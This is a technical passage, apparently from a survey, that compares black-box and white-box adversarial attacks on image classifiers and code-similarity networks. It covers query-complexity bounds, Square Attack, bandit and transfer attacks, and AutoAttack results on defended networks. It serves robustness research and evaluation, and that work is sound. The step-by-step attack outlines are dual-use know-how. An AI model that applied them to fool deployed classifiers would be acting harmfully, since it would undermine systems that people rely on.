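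Ilyas and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to test how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They gave a single-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's components and random signs for the rest. At ε = 0.05, the attack made the classifier err on more than 60% of photographs.

### An optimal estimate and what it assumes

*Prior Convictions* treats gradient estimation as the central problem of black-box attacks. The attacker may make a limited number of queries for the loss and has to return a unit vector ĝ that makes

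E[ĝ · g]

as large as possible, where g is the true gradient. The average runs over the random choices in the attacker's method.

Each finite difference along a direction aᵢ reveals the inner product aᵢ · g. After k of them the attacker has k equations, Ag = y, where the rows of A are the directions and y holds the measured values. With k far below d, infinitely many vectors g satisfy these equations. The least-squares method picks the shortest one, which is

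ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y.

The measurements determine only the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the k directions. If the rest is equally likely to point any way, the best guess for it is zero, which is why the attacker chooses the shortest vector that fits the measurements. The same symmetry gave the attacker with a surrogate for a linear classifier no reason to turn away from the surrogate's weight vector.

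When the attacker measures as many directions as the image has pixel values, and the measurement errors are normally distributed, least squares provably has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the gradient. With far fewer directions, the shortest solution provably has the lowest variance among estimates that fit all the measurements exactly.

NES gives almost the same estimate as least squares. In this notation its estimate is Aᵀy, which omits only the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹. Random directions in a very large space are nearly at right angles to each other, so with suitable scaling AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the factor has little effect. Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, but it is very loose. For 100 queries and d = 300,000, it allows the two estimates' inner products with g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², although the inner product for least squares can never exceed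 ‖g‖². A calculation from the spread of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ supports their conclusion better, putting the difference at no more than about 4% in a typical case.

Ilyas and colleagues beat NES, then the best gradient-estimation attack available, by letting the attacker use prior knowledge about the gradient. Until then, the earlier results had seemed to show that black-box attacks had reached their limit.

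An attacker can get some of the missing information about the gradient from earlier steps. Along the path of an NES attack, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES discards its estimate after each step, so it repeatedly uses queries to obtain nearly the same information.

Neighbouring pixels provide more. They tend to have similar values, and the gradient tends to be similar there too. The attacker can therefore estimate one number for each square tile of the image. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, the number of unknowns on Inception v3 falls from 268,203 to about 7,450. If c is the cosine between the true gradient and its tiled version, k random directions now give a cosine of about

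6c · √(k/d).

Tiling is therefore better whenever c exceeds 1/6. Ilyas and colleagues found that the tiled gradient stayed fairly close to the true one even with large tiles.

Their attack uses both kinds of knowledge. It borrows its method from bandit optimisation, the study of choosing actions when one learns only the cost of the action taken. The attacker keeps a running guess v at the gradient and repeats these steps:

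1. Draw a random direction u and form two altered guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
2. Move the image slightly along each guess and query the loss both times.
3. Shift v towards the guess that raised the loss more.
4. Move the image along v, within the budget, and keep v for the next round.

Keeping v uses the similarity between successive gradients, and storing it as tiles uses the similarity between pixels. Each round takes two queries. The table gives results for Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. The averages include only successful attacks.

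| Attack | Success rate, ℓ∞ | Average queries, ℓ∞ | Success rate, ℓ₂ | Average queries, ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 77.8% | 1,735 | 65.6% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, earlier steps only | 88.4% | 1,781 | 69.6% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, earlier steps and tiles | 95.4% | 1,117 | 84.5% | 1,858 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the middle row's average is slightly higher than NES's because the attack in that row also succeeded on harder photographs. On the photographs where NES succeeded, that attack averaged 1,214 queries, and the version with tiles averaged 703.

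Every attack in the table had the same model, perturbation budget, feedback and query limit, so at least 17.6 points of NES's remaining gap to white-box attacks in the ℓ∞ norm came from weaker optimisation. Since no white-box attack can exceed 100% success, lack of access could explain at most 4.6 points in the ℓ∞ norm and 15.5 in the ℓ₂ norm on this model with 10,000 queries.

On VGG16, an older network, the bandit attack failed more often than NES in the ℓ₂ norm (on 17.2% of photographs, against 11.6%), although it used fewer than half as many queries when it succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues had tuned the settings of both attacks on Inception v3 only. They also considered assuming that most of the gradient is concentrated in a few components, which would have let them estimate it with far fewer queries, but they found this was not true in any of the representations they tried.

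The optimality theorems still hold, but only for attackers who treat the gradient as an arbitrary unknown vector. They also don't cover attacks that aim for something other than the full gradient. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) estimates only the sign of each component, which is all that a gradient step needs under an ℓ∞ constraint. Random-search attacks such as Square Attack don't estimate a gradient at all. A proof that black-box attacks are limited would have to cover these methods and account for any knowledge about images and networks that an attacker could realistically have.

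### Lower bounds for optimisation without gradients

Optimisation theory sets limits on every method that uses only function values. The theorems concern minimising an unknown function, and maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. They give the error of the best possible method on the hardest function in a stated class, where the error is the function's value at the method's answer minus its true minimum.

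Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with at least a certain curvature everywhere. If each answer contains random noise of variance σ², the expected error after T queries is at least

c · √(dσ²/T)

for some constant c. With noisy gradients, the error falls in proportion to 1/T. Cutting the error to a tenth thus takes a hundred times as many function values but only ten times as many gradients. Without noise the disadvantage is much smaller, and methods using function values can match the rate of gradient methods up to a factor that depends on a low power of d. Most classifiers return the same scores each time, so the bound for noisy answers matters mainly when a defender randomises the scores, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes.

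*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) considers convex functions of d variables that are averages over random samples. Reaching error a takes on the order of 1/a² rounds if each round gives the gradient for one sample, d/a² if it gives two function values for the same sample, and at least d²/a² if it gives a single noisy value. With m values per round, the number of rounds is about d/(ma²), so the disadvantage relative to using gradients disappears as m approaches d.

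Using random directions takes two queries per round and d times as many rounds, so each gradient step requires 2d queries, as many as measuring every coordinate. Random directions therefore save no queries in the worst case. The savings on photographs come from features of the problem, such as decision boundaries that lie well within the perturbation budget and neighbouring pixels that are similar.

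The dependence on d can be stronger when the functions have sharp edges. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, proves that any deterministic method needs at least about d²/log d exact function values to reach an error of order 1/√d. With gradients, about d queries are enough. In the proof, an opponent answers each query in a way that keeps many functions possible. If the queries stop too early, two functions with minima far apart fit all the answers, and no single point can be a good solution for both. An AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, found the proof, and Kerger checked it and published a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

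All these bounds allow the error to shrink towards zero as the number of queries grows. A method from 1996 matches Kerger's bound up to logarithmic factors, so the attacker in this setting reaches the required accuracy with roughly d² queries. The theorems prove that an attacker without gradients may have to be slower, but they don't limit its eventual success rate to below V.

When the number of queries is fixed, an attack that needs more of them can also succeed less often. The difference can be calculated exactly for the linear classifier. With the same budget and distances to the boundary as before, a white-box attacker succeeds on 50% of inputs. If the attacker has measured only a share s of the d directions, the best possible perturbation has a cosine of √s with the weight vector. If the attacker also has a surrogate whose cosine is 0.6, the best possible cosine is √(0.36 + 0.64s).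 The highest possible success rates, apart from tiny effects of chance, are as follows.

| Share of directions measured | Ceiling without a surrogate | Ceiling with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 1% | 5% | 30.3% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 32.6% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Lack of white-box access hinders the attacker a lot at the top of the table and not at all at the bottom. The surrogate gives the attacker part of the gradient before the first query, as the assumptions in *Prior Convictions* do.

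The general theorems don't give a similar table for a deep network. A worst-case bound for convex functions also holds for any larger class that contains them, but it shows only that some function in the class is hard. A particular network's loss may be much easier. The attacker also doesn't need to maximize the loss and can stop as soon as the label changes. For nonconvex functions, theorists often aim only to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. Chaudhry (2025), in *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods*, counts the function values needed to do this. The classifier may still label the image at such a point correctly, and a white-box attack that follows the gradient can get stuck there too.

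### Recent query counts

Attacks on ordinary classifiers need far fewer queries than the worst-case theorems suggest. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries per image, while attacks that see only labels need thousands. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a gradient estimate from 36 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.015 with the true gradient. Attacks that succeed with so few queries must be using images very close to a decision boundary or good advance guesses about which changes fool a classifier.

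Such counts are hard to compare because the attacks change the input by different amounts. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) lists 145 queries for NES, 13 for the bandit attack and 7 for Square Attack under the ℓ∞ norm, and all three reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. But the changes made by NES had a Euclidean length of 0.87, compared with about 4.3 for the other two. In the same comparison, attacks that used only labels took between 27 and 1,158 queries, so they do not always need thousands.

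*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports attacks that use 360 or 720 queries per image. These attacks create the altered picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and do not keep every pixel within a fixed ε of its original value, so their higher query counts do not mean that they search less efficiently than Square Attack.

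## When attackers with less access succeed more often

In some published tests, the attack with less access had the higher measured success rate. Yet extra access can't lower the best rate an attacker could reach, because the attacker can ignore it. A white-box attacker can imitate any black-box method, and an attacker who receives scores can discard them and keep only the label.

Let M₁ be the measured rate of the attacker with less access and M₂ the rate of the attacker with more, and let C₁ and C₂ be their ceilings. Since M₁ ≤ C₁ ≤ C₂, it follows that

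C₂ − M₂ ≥ M₁ − M₂.

If a label-only attack succeeds on 60% of images and an attack using scores succeeds on 45%, the score attack is at least 15 points below the best rate possible with scores. The best possible label-only rate, C₁, could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, because the inequality sets no upper limit on it. So when a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the result does not measure the black-box optimisation shortfall, B* − B.

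The argument assumes that both attackers have the same images, goal and perturbation budget, and that the better-informed one has enough compute to run the other's attack. It applies to each image as well as to the average success rate. Suppose a white-box attack fools 60 of 100 images and a black-box attack fools 50, including 10 that the white-box attack missed. An attacker with the weights could run both and fool 70.

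### A random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, searched for adversarial examples without computing or estimating gradients. Their attack uses the model's scores to lower the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. When the margin falls below zero, the model errs. In the ℓ∞ norm the attack works as follows:

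1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, reset the whole square to the original pixels plus ε or minus ε.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square only if the margin fell.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink over time, until the model errs or the queries run out.

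On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares start 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 over 10,000 queries.

Square changes suit convolutional networks because the first layer processes the image through small square windows. A change can alter a window's output most when it fills the window. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete windows of 3 by 3 pixels, while rectangles with the same area contain fewer: 14 for a 4 by 9 rectangle and 10 for a 3 by 12 strip. Against ResNet-50, the attack averaged 73 queries with squares and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign. Both versions fooled the network on every photograph.

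Square Attack failed on 0.3% of photographs and the bandit attack on 3.4% when each attacked Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Lack of access could therefore explain at most 0.3 percentage points of any gap between black-box and white-box success rates on those photographs.

These networks had no defences, but the reversals appeared on networks trained to resist attack. The table shows error rates under attack from one such test, on digit classifiers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and then attacked with perturbations limited in Euclidean norm. Under this limit, Square Attack moves some of the change from one square of the image to another. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image, while projected gradient descent (PGD) had access to the network's weights.

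| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one random start (white-box) | 20.4% | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| PGD, 100 random starts (white-box) | 40.2% | 64.0% | 87.3% |
| Bandit attack (black-box) | 19.9% | 67.6% | 87.5% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 83.3% | 97.6% | 99.4% |

At ε = 2.0, even PGD with 100 starts had a success rate at least 43 points below the best achievable with access to the weights. At ε = 2.5, the bandit attack also beat PGD, but it was not close to its own limit. Square Attack's results, with the same access and query limit, put the black-box ceiling at least 30 points higher.

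Square Attack also did well compared with white-box attacks that other researchers had spent years improving. Those researchers had used two robust digit classifiers as public benchmarks, with ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm and no limit on computation. On the classifier trained with a method called TRADES, Square Attack left 92.58% of digits correctly classified, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack. On the other classifier, Square Attack was slightly weaker than the best white-box attack, leaving 88.25% correctly classified compared with 88.13%. These results took up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000.

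### Gradient masking

The usual explanation for such reversals is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of little use for finding its errors, although the errors still exist. A gradient describes the loss only very close to the current image. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A change of size ε can still push many pixels to the next level and change the label.

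Training on single-step attacks can produce a similar effect without rounding, and it also hampers attacks that estimate gradients. Square Attack compares images that differ by up to 2ε across a whole square, so it can cross a flat region.

An attacker with the weights can often get around the masking. In the rounding example, they can compute the loss on the rounded image but calculate the gradient as if rounding had changed nothing. Sometimes extra computation is enough. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier defended by a training method called clean logit pairing. One run of Square Attack raised the classifier's error rate to 93.9%, compared with 37.6% for PGD from a single start. With 10,000 starts, PGD reached 95.9%. Against a related defense, logit squeezing, PGD with 10,000 starts reached 95.0%, still below Square Attack's 97.4%.

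*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends that anyone claiming to have built a robust model run both gradient-based white-box attacks and gradient-free attacks, and compare the results image by image. If the gradient-free attack often succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the evaluator should look for a fault in the white-box attack before crediting the defence. The paper also recommends including a label-only attack, because a defence that hides small changes in the scores can also block attacks that rely on scores.

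White-box attacks should do no worse than black-box ones, but the claim that they should do strictly better is too strong. Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph, so no white-box attack could have beaten it there. A white-box attack that does better than a black-box one isn't necessarily strong, because the black-box attack may fail on the same images. In 2019, gradient-free attacks failed most often because the model randomised its own computation.

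The rule has no equivalent for weak black-box attacks. Researchers expect black-box attacks to lose to white-box attacks, so when one does, they have no particular reason to check whether it was badly tuned. Published gaps may therefore include black-box failures that researchers would have investigated if a white-box attack had failed instead.

### Compiled code

A white-box attack can also lose to a black-box attack when its gradients are good. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* tested three networks, Gemini, GMN and SAFE, that rate the similarity of two compiled functions from 0 to 1. The attacker may insert instructions behind a condition that is never true, so the program behaves as before. An untargeted attack succeeds if the modified function's similarity to the original falls to 0.5 or less. A targeted attack succeeds if its similarity to a chosen, unrelated function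 rises to at least 0.8.

The black-box method, Spatial Greedy, keeps a list of 400 candidate instructions. At each step it tries every candidate in every permitted place, querying the network each time, and usually inserts the instruction that helped most. It then refreshes the list, mostly with random instructions but partly with ones similar in meaning to those that worked best. With 20 permitted places, it makes about 8,000 queries per inserted instruction. The researchers set no limit on queries.

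The white-box method, GCAM, follows the gradient through the numerical features that represent the code inside the network, then rounds the result to the nearest real instructions. The table gives each method's success rate in its best setting, with the black-box rate first.

| Task | Gemini | GMN | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 53.9% vs 39.5% | 91.6% vs 84.6% | 90.6% vs 88.4% |
| Targeted, random pairs of functions | 27.5% vs 31.6% | 59.7% vs 38.3% | 60.7% vs 21.8% |
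| Targeted, functions of similar length | 22.0% vs 36.6% | 51.7% vs 55.9% | 83.4% vs 27.4% |

Spatial Greedy won six of the nine comparisons. It could insert at most 60 instructions, whereas GCAM could insert far more on Gemini and GMN. In the three comparisons that GCAM won, its successful attacks inserted an average of 96 to 689 instructions, so those wins may come from the larger budget rather than from access to the weights. In a smaller targeted test on 63 functions from the Mirai malware, Spatial Greedy again did better on GMN and SAFE, and GCAM did better on Gemini.

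To check for masked gradients, the researchers let GCAM choose any feature values, including ones that no real code could produce. Its success rate rose to between 86% and 99.8% on targeted attacks and at least 97% on untargeted ones. The gradients evidently led to errors, and the researchers think the attack lost most of its effectiveness when the features were translated back into real instructions. The true vulnerability counts only changes that an attacker can make to working code, so these high rates are not estimates of it.

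### Black-box attackers compared with each other

When both attackers are black-box and the one with less feedback succeeds more often, the result does show that the one with more feedback is optimising less well than it could. Suya and colleagues found such a reversal in a preliminary test where the attacker saw only the top label and its score, could make 100,000 queries and had to produce one chosen wrong label. The attacker can't see the chosen label's score until that label ranks first, so Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to start from a photograph that already gets that label and move it gradually towards the original photograph while keeping the label on top.

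The adapted attack clearly beat the only earlier attack designed for this kind of feedback, a version of NES, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both. An attacker who sees the top score could ignore it and run SignFlip, so the attacks designed to use that score fell short of the best possible success rate by at least SignFlip's lead. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time, while attacks that see every score nearly always succeed. The best possible success rate with the top score alone is therefore at least about 20%, and these figures don't rule out 100%.

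Unequal access can also make an old attack look worse than it is. ODS-RGF, which combines queries with surrogate models, averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which had no surrogates, averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates simply by trying a transfer attack first and running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed. This combination averaged 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

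Running time changes the rankings too. Among label-only attacks, one based on Bayesian optimisation (BayesOpt) succeeded more often than RayS when both had few queries. But RayS succeeded far more often when both had the same running time, because BayesOpt needs a lot of local computation to choose each query.

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of gradient steps. Suya and colleagues instead gave each targeted attack 30 minutes per batch of five photographs. One attack, MIDI-FGSM, had a success rate below 20% after the usual 40 steps and nearly 80% when run for long enough. It used the same surrogates throughout and made no queries, so stopping early had lowered its success rate by about 60 percentage points. It also overtook SMI-FGSM, which had looked slightly better at equal step counts but took nearly twice as long per step.

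However, a transfer attacker cannot easily tell when to stop. The altered photographs fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept growing. An attacker without queries can't tell when success peaks, so the success rate at the best step is higher than the attacker could reliably achieve.

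## Adversarially trained image classifiers, where the gap remains large

With enough queries, attackers who see an ordinary image classifier's scores can fool it on nearly every photograph, so little or no gap remains for these classifiers. Networks are much harder to fool after adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy tested black-box attacks on such networks in *RobustBlack* (first posted December 2024, revised by February 2026). On an adversarially trained ResNet50, the white-box success rate was 43.84% and the best black-box rate was 16.05%.

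### AutoAttack, the white-box standard

The white-box rate comes from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because many published defences had passed only weak tests. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts a success if any of them works:

1. Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
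2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, aimed at the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, the random search with squares, with 5,000 queries.

Ordinary projected gradient descent uses a fixed step size, and its loss often stops rising well below the maximum. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

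The second loss deals with a form of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, the labels stay the same, but the probability of the top label comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio of score differences. In its untargeted form, it is

L = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct label's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves L unchanged.

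Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended networks. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the developers had published, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made it the standard test for a public leaderboard of defended networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, so its success rate is a lower bound on the true vulnerability V.

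AutoAttack includes the black-box Square Attack, so it is not purely a white-box attack and cannot do worse than its own run of Square Attack. This hardly affects the result on large photographs. Croce and Hein tested one adversarially trained ImageNet network that labelled 27.7% of photographs correctly after AutoAttack's second attack alone and 27.6% after all four of its attacks.

### Fourteen attacks on nine defended networks

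Djilani and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They limited perturbations to ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a quarter of the limit common in research on transfer attacks. They first ran nine transfer attacks and four query-based attacks on two ResNet50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They then added a tenth transfer attack and tested nine defended networks from RobustBench.

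Two of the attacks with queries, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, use no surrogates and could make 1,000 queries per photograph. The other two combine queries with surrogates:

- TREMBA trains a generator network on four surrogates. The generator turns a short list of numbers into a perturbation, and the attacker adjusts those numbers with natural evolution strategies, using about 4,000 queries.
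- BASES attacks a weighted average of ten surrogates. After each attempt it queries the target and changes how much weight each surrogate gets. It does this 20 times by default.

The table gives success rates on seven of the nine networks. The first three received standard adversarial training, and the other four also received extensive pre-training, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging.

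| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 4.06% | 2.36% |
| ResNet50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 3.56% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 3.22% | 2.35% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 1.14% | 0.96% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
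| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% |

With Square Attack as the black-box attack, the measured gap is 27.8 percentage points on ResNet50 and 17.3 on Swin-L, so the better defences have smaller gaps. But Square Attack's success rate falls slightly as a share of AutoAttack's, from 37% on ResNet50 to 33% on Swin-L, so in relative terms the better defences put black-box attackers at a slightly greater disadvantage.

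Swin-L ranked first on the leaderboard when Djilani and colleagues chose their networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a newer Swin-L from another team in first place.

Djilani and colleagues suggest that the stronger defences work because they make the target's decision boundaries differ from the surrogate's. This could explain the results for TREMBA and BASES, but Square Attack uses no surrogate, and its success rate also fell by almost half. A simpler explanation is that the stronger networks have fewer adversarial examples for any attacker to find.

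Adversarial training may explain the gap by moving the decision boundary further from the image, so that an attacker needs a more accurate direction to reach it. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers and a linear classifier, an attacker using random directions needs about 750 queries to reach a boundary at a distance of 5% of ε, and about 193,000 to reach one at 80% of ε. A white-box attacker succeeds in both cases. Real attacks use knowledge about images and do much better than random directions, but the calculation illustrates how adversarial training could make a query budget that is ample against an ordinary network far too small.

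### The effect of more queries

The results that most favour a limit come from tests that gave attackers more queries. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the number of queries against the adversarially trained ResNet50, the success rate of BASES rose only from 13.76% to 14.05%, and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%. These rates are higher than those in the table because the attacks were allowed larger perturbations (ε = 16/255). *RobustBlack* gives no AutoAttack rate at that ε, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

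Doubling TREMBA's queries added between 3.8 and 5.7 points on the nine defended networks, so it had not reached a plateau. Doubling the feedback to BASES from 20 rounds to 40 added at most 0.3 points on any of them, but its design can explain that. BASES adjusts only the ten weights on its surrogates. Once those weights are close to the best available, more feedback cannot help, even if the target has many adversarial examples that no weighting of these surrogates would lead to.

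Djilani and colleagues quadrupled both attacks' budgets at ε = 4/255 to test whether a lack of computation explained the low success rates, and concluded that it did not. TREMBA's budget increased to about 16,000 queries, and its success rate on the defended ResNet50 rose from 3.56% to 5.24%. BASES took four times as many gradient steps on the surrogates in each round but received no extra feedback from the target, and its success rate fell from 2.83% to 2.56%.

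However, Square Attack reached 16.05% on the same network with only 1,000 queries. An attacker allowed 16,000 queries could run Square Attack and stop after 1,000, so TREMBA with the larger budget was at least 10.8 points below the best possible black-box result. TREMBA's small gain is therefore weak evidence of how far a better attack could go.

Giving Square Attack more queries would be the more useful test. Andriushchenko and colleagues call 10,000 queries per photograph the standard ImageNet budget, ten times what Square Attack had here. *RobustBlack* mentions a 79% success rate for Square Attack, but one passage links it to ε = 16/255 with twice as many queries, and another presents it as the rate before adversarial training. The figure is therefore too unclear to measure the effect of extra queries.

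### Robust surrogates

The attackers in the tests so far used ordinary networks as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues then replaced these with adversarially trained networks, whose weights are also public. This gave the attacker no new access to the target. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with adversarially trained ones, at ε = 4/255. MI-FGSM is the transfer attack with momentum, and GHOST is one that randomly varies its surrogate's internal connections at each step to imitate a group of networks.

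| Target | MI-FGSM | GHOST | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, undefended | 51.62% → 15.96% | 49.36% → 17.95% | 81.08% → 17.94% |
| ResNet18, defended | 0.98% → 12.44% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 2.36% → 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 1.16% → 12.02% |
| Swin-L, defended | 0.51% → 8.94% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.26% → 12.55% |

With a robust surrogate, MI-FGSM used no queries and still fooled Swin-L slightly more often than Square Attack did with 1,000. BASES did better still, and its original result was at least 11.3 points below what an attacker with the same access could achieve. The best measured black-box success rate on Swin-L rose from 8.65% to 12.55%. This cuts the gap with AutoAttack from 17.3 points to 13.4, which is the most that lack of access can now account for.

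BASES improved so much partly because one of its robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller network that the developers of Swin-L had trained with the same kind of defence. An attacker facing an unfamiliar defence might not have such a similar surrogate. But MI-FGSM and GHOST improved by an even larger proportion using only a WideResNet-101-2, a convolutional network from a different team.

Robust surrogates worked badly on the undefended ResNet50, so an attacker has to match the surrogate to the target. Djilani and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty. It is a smaller one for an attacker who can query the target, because they can use each kind of surrogate to make an altered photograph, submit both and keep whichever works.

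Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 photographs and found that robust targets' gradients were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the networks had very different designs. In the linear example, a higher cosine between surrogate and target raised the maximum that an attacker without queries could achieve.

One exception supports this explanation. LGV, a transfer attack that continues training its surrogate at a high learning rate, rose only from 2.17% to 2.78% on the defended ResNet18. Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of the networks that LGV had produced from the robust surrogate and found no robustness left, so LGV had destroyed the property that made the surrogate useful. Under the same test, ten of GHOST's altered networks still labelled 51.54% of photographs correctly on average.

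A defence can also be stronger than another against white-box attacks but weaker against black-box ones. One of the nine targets mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Against this target, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of photographs, its lowest rate in the study, but BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.77%, nearly four times its rate on Swin-L. This is probably because the target's ordinary network shares errors with the surrogates.

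Better transfer methods also help when the surrogate stays the same. Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network at ε = 16/255 with perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. The network misclassified 40.6% of photographs under MI-FGSM, 41.9% under VMI-FGSM (one of the attacks in *RobustBlack*) and 49.7% under GRA, a stronger attack. These rates include photographs that the network gets wrong without an attack, so they are not comparable with those in *RobustBlack*, but the 7.8-point difference between VMI-FGSM and GRA is still optimisation shortfall.

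An attacker could also run BASES with robust surrogates and then Square Attack. On Swin-L, the combined success rate would be between 12.55% and 21.2%, depending on how many photographs both attacks succeed on, which *RobustBlack* does not report. Even 21.2% is below AutoAttack's 25.98%, so running one attack after the other would not close the gap.

### How to read a plateau

For a particular attack, let N be the number of queries it needs to fool a given image, with N infinite if it never succeeds. Its success rate after q queries is then

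S(q) = P[N ≤ q],

and doubling the number of queries adds P[q < N ≤ 2q]. This gives no information about images that need more than 2q queries. Suppose 15% of images need fewer than 1,000 queries, none needs between 1,000 and 20,000, and another 25% need between 20,000 and 100,000. The success rate would stay at 15% through four doublings, from 1,000 to 16,000 queries, and later rise to 40%.

Square Attack's curve can also flatten because of how the attacker sets up the run. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) explains that the attack's usual schedule shrinks the squares at fixed percentages of the total number of queries. After 1,000 queries, a run planned for that many is using very small squares, while a run planned for 10,000 is still trying large ones. Continuing a short run could therefore give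 a worse result than planning a long one from the start.

Yatsura and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a small neural network that chooses the size of the next square from the number of queries used and how often recent squares helped. A second network chooses the colours. They trained both on one robust CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights they had, then attacked other defended networks as black boxes. With the same number of queries, the new version improved on the fixed schedules by up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 networks and by up to 20% on networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the fixed schedules had not reached the best performance possible for a black-box attack.

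Even if more queries never improve an attack's results, this shows a limit only of that attack. *RayS* (2020) compares attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.4% of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Each black-box attack could make up to 40,000 queries per image, with ε = 0.031. HSJA, which uses only the predicted labels, left 76.8% correctly classified. RayS, with the same feedback and query budget, left 54.0%.

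RayS does better by simplifying the search. It considers only directions in which every number in the image changes by the same amount, up or down. It starts with the same sign for the whole image, then flips the signs of large blocks, and later of smaller ones. For each new direction, it first uses one query to test the shortest distance that has changed the label so far. If the network still classifies the image correctly, RayS drops the direction. Otherwise, it searches for a shorter distance. Its results settled after about 10,000 iterations, at a level one could not have predicted from HSJA's results.

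Attacks that use the network's output scores did better still on that network. Square Attack left 52.7% of images correctly classified, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, left 50.9%. The best white-box attack in the comparison, 100 steps of projected gradient descent, left 50.6%. AutoAttack would probably have found more errors, so the true gap is probably larger than 0.3 points. Still, label-only and score-based attacks both came close to a standard white-box attack on a defended network.

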